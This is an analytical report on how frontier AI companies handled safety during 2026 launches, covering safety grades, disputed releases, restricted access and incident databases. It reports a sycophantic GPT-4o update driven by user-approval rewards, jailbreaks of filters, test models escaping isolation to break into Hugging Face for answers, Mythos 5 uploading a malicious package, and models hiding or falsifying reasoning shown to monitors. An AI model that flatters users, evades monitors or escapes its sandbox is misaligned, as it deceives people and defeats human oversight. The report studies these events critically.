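Companies can release models rapidly and still get high grades. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic launched a new flagship every few weeks in 2026, yet they hold the top two places in both the July index and SaferAI's ranking. They also have more money for safety staff than most lower-ranked companies. The grades can't show whether either company would have been safer with fewer launches.

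Rapid releases also make scorecards go out of date. The institute's reviewers worked from evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so their July grades don't reflect how Anthropic handled that launch. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Whether grades have changed conduct

The best evidence that grades have changed companies' practices comes from the transparency index. After companies scored low in 2023, the researchers asked them to submit reports for the 2024 edition, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Much of this information would probably have stayed private without the request. But disclosing more doesn't necessarily mean that companies tested their models better, and several disclosed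 less the following year.

Five companies in the 2025 edition belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing grades can push the worst performers to improve without leading companies to compete for the top rank.

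Buyers don't seem to give developers an incentive to document safety thoroughly, at least for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a model was downloaded and how thoroughly its developer documented safety and acceptable use. But downloads are free, and large corporate customers may be more demanding.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half had answered it. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and answering a questionnaire is weak evidence that a company releases its models more safely. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond. Over the years that the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened earlier promises to pause development.

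Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place after publishing a fuller safety framework looks more encouraging, though Meta may have been responding to its grade, to the law, or to both. Four other companies also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The effect of grading alone would be easier to see in practices no law requires, such as human uplift trials, but the reviewers found no such trials for any of the nine flagship models.

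## Cases in which safety rules gave way to a launch

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of launching models that didn't meet the companies' own safety rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the rule that would have made it pause in that situation. The companies dispute much of this criticism, and the evidence that rivals influenced their decisions is much stronger in some cases than in others.

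### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that Sam Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google, leaving one week for safety evaluations that should have taken months. If this is true, OpenAI cut its testing short because of a rival's schedule. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and OpenAI could have chosen the same date after finishing its tests, simply to draw publicity away from Google. The tests in the newspaper's report also concerned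 catastrophes, so running them for longer might not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a distressed user over months of conversation.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

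During this part of training, the model writes answers and an algorithm makes highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. For example, an honest answer might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher rating (0.82 to 0.66) if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering one does (0.75 to 0.70) if approval counts for half. OpenAI believes something like this happened when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

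The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check this. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Since people often enjoy flattery, a trial that measured how much they liked the model was bound to miss the problem.

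OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could have exposed many people to the update. The company promised to block future launches over problems such as deception and poor reliability, even when user trials look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as big ones.

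OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline in its review. It hadn't planned to announce the update, so it is very unlikely to have been trying to upstage a rival. Competition for users may have led OpenAI to give their approval more weight, but a company without rivals also wants people to like its product. A longer testing period would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test for flattery or had taken its expert testers more seriously.

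### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protections against misuse by outsiders. When staff use the model on a large scale, it also requires protections against misalignment, meaning that the model works against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking might otherwise escape the company's controls.

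Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) partly supports the accusation. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the framework describes. The company replied that it didn't need those safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

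The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Another table lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. Low autonomy therefore seems to be something OpenAI should have demonstrated in its safeguards report, rather than a reason it didn't need one. A third table gives some support to OpenAI's reading, because it lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models rated High. Overall, though, the text better supports the Midas Project's reading.

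It is also uncertain whether the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitute benchmarks and expert judgement. According to the system card, the model couldn't solve any of the security firm Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the card also reports that CAISI saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. People had assigned the model that work, so the result doesn't show whether it could have acted alone.

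OpenAI had put far more effort into preventing misuse. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the filters and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they had to try. OpenAI decided that these didn't justify delaying the launch, because other safeguards remained in place and it could fix the weaknesses later. The framework allows that kind of judgement, but it is much harder to find a passage that allows OpenAI to leave out the misalignment safeguards.

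The dispute had legal consequences because California now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, while the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it when necessary.

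The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, reportedly after operating on their own for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, 2026). The break-in involved newer models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it shows how quickly a company's newer models can come to need a safeguard that the company considered unnecessary for an earlier one.

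OpenAI and Anthropic were watching each other's launch times. They had scheduled GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 for the same hour before Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier, according to ForkLog. But a contest over the hour of launch can't explain why OpenAI launched without adequate safeguards, since it had already spent five months on its internal monitoring and adequate safeguards might have taken months more. A record of OpenAI considering a longer delay and rejecting it because of Anthropic would be better evidence that competition was the cause, but the system card contains no such record.

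### Google's Deep Think and xAI's coding model

The Midas Project also objected to a Google launch a week later. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. As Gallagher quotes it, Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

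Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that its further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that Google had given the public an unannounced frontier model while citing tests of the old one.

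A jump in one score doesn't prove that the underlying model was new, because a model can score much higher when it uses more computing time on each question. But if Gallagher quotes the rule correctly, the source of the improvement doesn't matter, and a score that more than doubles is surely material. Google's further evaluations might have satisfied the rule, but outsiders couldn't see the results. The complaint is therefore better evidence that Google disclosed too little than that it skipped a test.

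xAI's framework left less room for argument. By Gallagher's account, the version of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.

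That explanation has some merit, since a coding model could do badly on MASK's questions and still report honestly whether its program works. But xAI could have measured honesty in coding tasks, or written an exemption into the framework it had published the week before. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in models that act on a computer than in those used only for chat.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, apparently meaning a dishonesty rate.) On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a model at 49% is hardly distinguishable from one that fails. A fixed threshold also gives a developer a reason to train a model until it just passes.

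Gallagher blames competition for the general weakening of safety commitments but offers no evidence that a rival's launch affected either of these dates. Google's update came a week after the OpenAI and Anthropic launches, but developers released a flagship model about every six days in 2026, so almost any launch would have come soon after a rival's.

### Why these disputes can't give a failure rate

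The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its cases are not a fair sample of launches. A company may never disclose that it delayed a model for two weeks to finish a test, or that it skipped a test. The true rate of violations could therefore be higher or lower than the published disputes suggest.

OpenAI's own review shows that a company can overrule its testers because users like a model. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a developer can use the document announcing a launch to settle what its own safety rule means. These two cases establish that such decisions happen, but not in what share of launches.

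To estimate how often launches violate companies' own safety frameworks, a researcher could choose launches at random, list what each company's framework required, and check whether the company had done it. The estimate would be rough at first. If the researcher found three violations in 40 launches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The researcher would need internal records to find out how many of the violations were due to competition, and lawsuits may eventually make those records public.

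### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to put specific safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment to pause.

Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for its new policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). These statements are more direct evidence of competitive pressure than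 there is for any of the disputed launches, although Anthropic was responding to the race in general and not to a particular rival's release.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because reaching a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy is the sort of convenient judgement such pressure would encourage. But Anthropic could have addressed the problem without dropping its promise to pause, by letting an outside evaluator decide when a model had reached a threshold.

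People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on Karnofsky's post replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told people to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, since employees may have left out that condition when they described the policy.

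The change probably didn't break California's law. According to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it and kept the detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. Anthropic could then weaken those commitments without changing its legal obligations. OpenAI had less flexibility over GPT-5.3-Codex because its critics could treat its detailed framework as legally binding.

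### Clauses that depend on competitors

Karnofsky's defence relies on a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause if rivals don't match it. OpenAI's framework has one too. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet these conditions:

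- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and those on a rival's equally capable model stop only 40%. If every attacker would switch to the rival's model, weakening OpenAI's safeguards until they stop only 41% would do little extra harm. The same change could do a lot of harm if many attackers only know how to use ChatGPT, or if the rival soon fixes its model.

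OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but the condition only requires its safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all end up with safeguards just above those of the least careful company. The requirement not to increase overall risk is a stronger protection, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement. Open-weight models make the problem more pressing, because a single irreversible release could permanently justify weaker safeguards elsewhere.

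The clause's requirement of a public announcement has some value. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by reinterpreting its framework instead of invoking the clause, so it didn't have to show that a rival was less careful or that the overall risk hadn't risen. Companies may never need the formal exceptions to their rules if they can decide what those rules mean.

### Whether pausing alone makes things worse

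The defence of Anthropic's decision is that a careful company that pauses hands the lead to less careful ones. Whether this defence holds depends on how much less careful they are. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of leading the field and, if it leads, a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A pause would cut that 5% to 2%, but would also cut the company's chance of leading from 70% to 40%. If its rival would have a 15% chance of causing a disaster when leading, the pause raises the total risk from 8% to 9.8%. If the rival's chance is 8%, the pause lowers the total risk slightly, from 5.9% to 5.6%. With these numbers, a unilateral pause raises the total risk only if the rival's chance is above 9%.

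In Gan's model of three equally careful labs, one lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe even though the others keep racing. Anthropic's argument therefore needs evidence that the labs likely to overtake it would be substantially more dangerous. The argument also assumes that a pause would last long enough for those labs to take the lead, and that they wouldn't slow down in response.

But nearly every company can make the same argument. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, eight of the nine companies could truthfully point to a rival with a lower score. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. If all these companies accept the argument, none of them pauses, even when they would all prefer a joint pause.

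This shows that the argument can't justify what the companies do together, even if each is right about its own position, and that a promise to pause if rivals also pause would be more useful than no promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI's post of 30 November proposes thresholds that developers could pass only if they showed that their safeguards were adequate, but it doesn't define the first threshold.

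Companies may also overestimate how much a pause would hurt their competitive position. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models set it back competitively. Yet about two weeks after announcing the pause, it launched GPT-6 Astra and took first place on Epoch's index. The pause affected future training, so any ground OpenAI lost may show only in later models.

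## Cases in which a release was restricted or delayed

OpenAI's August pause was one of several occasions in 2026 when a developer or the US government held back a frontier model. Rivals usually had a fairly similar model on general sale at the same time, so these cases allow a comparison of restricted and unrestricted release. The comparison is rough because the models held back were the ones people thought most dangerous.

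| Model | Who held it back | Who could use it meanwhile | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, from 7 April | More than 50 selected organisations | 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, from 12 June | No customers | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | US government, from 12 June | No customers | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for others |
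| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request, from 26 June | About 20 partners | 13 days |

### A head start for defenders

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

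If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers may exploit flaws before defenders can write fixes and users can install them. Project Glasswing therefore gave the model to defenders first. Its eleven launch partners, all American, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything this capable to the public.

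Some observers suspected that the announcement was a marketing exercise. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which OpenAI also withheld while promoting its dangers. Anthropic surely gained publicity, but later tests support its claim that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models.

### How much the head start explains

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts the flaws that 21 large software makers and open-source projects added to a public register. In June they disclosed about 1,550 flaws rated high or critical, 3.2 times their monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. In July the total reached about 2,500. Register entries change after publication, and Epoch AI had first reported about 1,500 flaws for June, more than 3.5 times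 the earlier record.

Other organisations' disclosures hardly changed at first. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 2,926 high or critical flaws from all organisations in March and 4,125 in June. The 21 organisations published at most about 490 of March's flaws, since that was their record, so everyone else published at least 2,436. In June everyone else published about 2,575, an increase of at most 6%, while the 21 organisations more than tripled their output. At least eight of the 21 are Glasswing launch partners or belong to one. One would expect this pattern if early access to powerful models drove the increase.

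However, the partners received free computing time and a strong reason to search, as well as a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools.

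Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. On Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This skill also helps defenders, because demonstrating an attack can show that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms.

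This evidence doesn't isolate the benefit of letting defenders go first, because a public release in April would also have led to a surge in disclosures, and perhaps in attacks. The head start prevented harm only if defenders fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, and counts of disclosures don't measure how often that happened. Defenders also seem to have found flaws faster than they could fix and publish them. Anthropic said that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. In June, the 21 organisations disclosed less than a sixth of that number, and some of those flaws may not have come from the project.

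OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, which allows a partial comparison. No cyber catastrophe followed, which is mild evidence that publicly releasing a model with strong hacking skills was tolerable. The evidence is weaker for Mythos Preview, which was much better at developing exploits. OpenAI started its own programme for trusted defenders two weeks later, so some of June's disclosures may have come from its models.

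Disclosures kept rising after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July. All organisations together published 8,492 high- or critical-severity flaws in October, about twice as many as in June. Restricted programmes were also growing, so it is unclear how much public access contributed to the rise.

### The June withdrawals

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Anthropic's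 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

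If those results are right, the withdrawal barely hindered attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 the same evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it says CAISI researchers also considered its safeguards extremely strong. A defender of the order could reply that officials could not have known on 12 June whether the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, but that argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of 19 days.

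The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it interrupted harmless programming work more often than the old one. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

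The order did not apply to Anthropic's rivals. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and the Center for AI Safety reports that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced a tool that it said matched Mythos. An announcement is much weaker evidence than a test result, but an order to one American company could not slow 360 down.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find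 it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these. A common scale could prevent another withdrawal over a minor fault, although some of the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks would be rated.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 partners

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, and The Stack relays Bloomberg's figure of 20 partners. OpenAI complied but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others.

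OpenAI had already done much of its safety testing, and had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. It wanted the preview partly to find out whether those safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty trusted partners can reveal such problems, but they are unlikely to reveal much about misuse, because the government and OpenAI picked partners with little reason to misuse the model.

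GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) confirms that it reached ChatGPT, Codex and the API. *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (Axios, 2026) predicted that the launch, coming only days after Fable 5's return, would intensify competition. The government had delayed that competition by about two weeks, but both companies still had the same reasons to hurry. Ordinary launches can also give insiders early access for longer than two weeks. The head of one AI startup told followers before the public launch that he had been testing the new model for months.

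### Harm before launch

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows that holding back a launch does not prevent a model from causing harm during testing. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were being tested on hacking ability in an environment that was meant to be isolated. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had begun to contain it before OpenAI made contact.

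The more capable model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring six months of testing before launch would not have applied to it. Longer testing might have increased the danger, since each test of this kind gives a model another chance to escape. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, which makes sense only if the test environment is secure.

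OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which somewhat slowed its work. Anthropic had failures too, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's real public software library, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

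The break-in also showed a drawback of restricted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after Hugging Face had resorted to a Chinese open-weight model. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said AI safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Fortune, 2026). Wider access would have helped in this case. But Hugging Face was the victim of an AI attack, so its experience is also a reason to worry about giving everyone the most capable models.

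### The autumn proposals

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to advance capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the plan. Companies would take in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and democratic governments would then try to persuade authoritarian governments to join. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

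At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted the time to address safety and security concerns, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

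Delaying training addresses dangers that delaying a launch would miss, such as a model breaking out of a test before release. But the delay is short. At its recent pace, Epoch's capability index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, a little less than the average gap between one record and the next. Fourteen days is about ten working days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. The waiting period's value will depend on which tests Anthropic runs during it and whether a bad result can extend it.

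OpenAI's proposals are broader but less definite. The company called for shared safety thresholds, and Altman promoted its chief scientist's plan for industry-wide limits on AI development. A spokesperson also said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. OpenAI's August pause was a firmer step because it stopped a training run.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, running the same tests for longer might produce false reassurance.

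Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk, so readers can't tell from the article what share of staff agrees with them. Anthropic accepted part of their argument in its reply. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

### Whose interest a slowdown serves

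A company that is ahead can benefit if everyone slows down together, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why one of the competing companies should help decide how fast they all may go.

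Writing about the August lull, Siegler also mentioned suspicions that the leading companies were trying to keep newcomers out, control their spending before selling shares, or hide a shortage of computing power. A company could have any of these motives and still have sincere safety concerns.

A proposal is better judged by its details than by its author's motives. Anthropic's delay applies to its own training and gives rivals time to catch up, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to keep them out. A law that froze every developer's progress would benefit the leading companies much more, especially if compliance required a large safety staff. Outside evaluators might be able to tell whether a company used a delay for safety work or would have needed the time anyway.

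In some formal models, one lab's restraint helps much less than a rule that applies to all labs, which gives Anthropic a good reason to ask for legislation as well as acting alone. Anthropic announced its delay only days ago, so there is little evidence yet on whether rivals will follow.

### The costs of holding back

When a release is restricted, most customers lose the new model's advantage over the best model they can still use. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic customers could use Opus 4.8, which completes roughly 8 fewer of every 100 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The loss would be much smaller for easy work that both models do well. A security team might lose more, because a small improvement in hacking ability can determine whether a model finds a flaw at all.

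The benefits of a restriction shrink over time because open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Defenders have to use those months to fix their software. Glasswing gave them a model and money for this, whereas the June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders too.

Restricted access is unequal, but some of its benefits reach people without access. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner. These updates don't fix flaws in software that a hospital or small company writes for itself. In October, Anthropic opened its programme for security professionals to applicants at three levels of access, which should reduce this problem for organisations that have a security team to apply.

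Some people in the debate Mills describes would keep frontier models inside their developers and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This can work for some purposes. If a company used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, anyone could use the proof without using the model. But the company would decide which problems its best model worked on and who could buy the results.

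A developer that withholds a model could keep using it to build better ones in private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes mutual restraint between developers harder. Governments and outside researchers would also know less about withheld models, unless evaluators inside the companies could examine them and publish their findings.

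## Harms recorded after release and how experts rank them

After a model's release, most public evidence about the harm it causes comes from journalists, lawsuits and the companies themselves. Researchers collect these reports in databases, which are good evidence of what kinds of harm happen but much weaker evidence of how often they happen or whether rushed launches cause them.

### How the databases work

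The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report. Editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include it, and merge reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Stanford HAI considers the records relatively reliable, but warns that manual editing is slow and that the collection over-represents English-language news and well-publicised cases.

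The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that relies on language models instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards the irrelevant ones. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. It then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles.

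Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar events in the monitor and merges duplicates. It adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries, so a long court case could appear as several incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two entries dated 12 September 2026 for what seems to be the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow AI development. Both are classified as hazards. On 1 December, the monitor apparently listed one breach of Canadian government networks twice. One of those entries also covered a British safety test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, so the incident count includes a test.

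### Counts up to late 2026

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

The AI Incident Database numbers its entries in order, so its recent growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton covers 108 for November to January. The database added 109 more from February to April 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 for May to July. By mid-November, the database had added another 210.

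These figures show when editors created an entry, not when the harm happened. At least 37 of the 148 entries from May to July concern events in 2025, which would raise that year's published total by a tenth. At least ten more concern earlier years. A comparison of this year with last year therefore sets an unfinished count against a more complete one.

Editors' choices also affect which harms are recorded. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political manipulation concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

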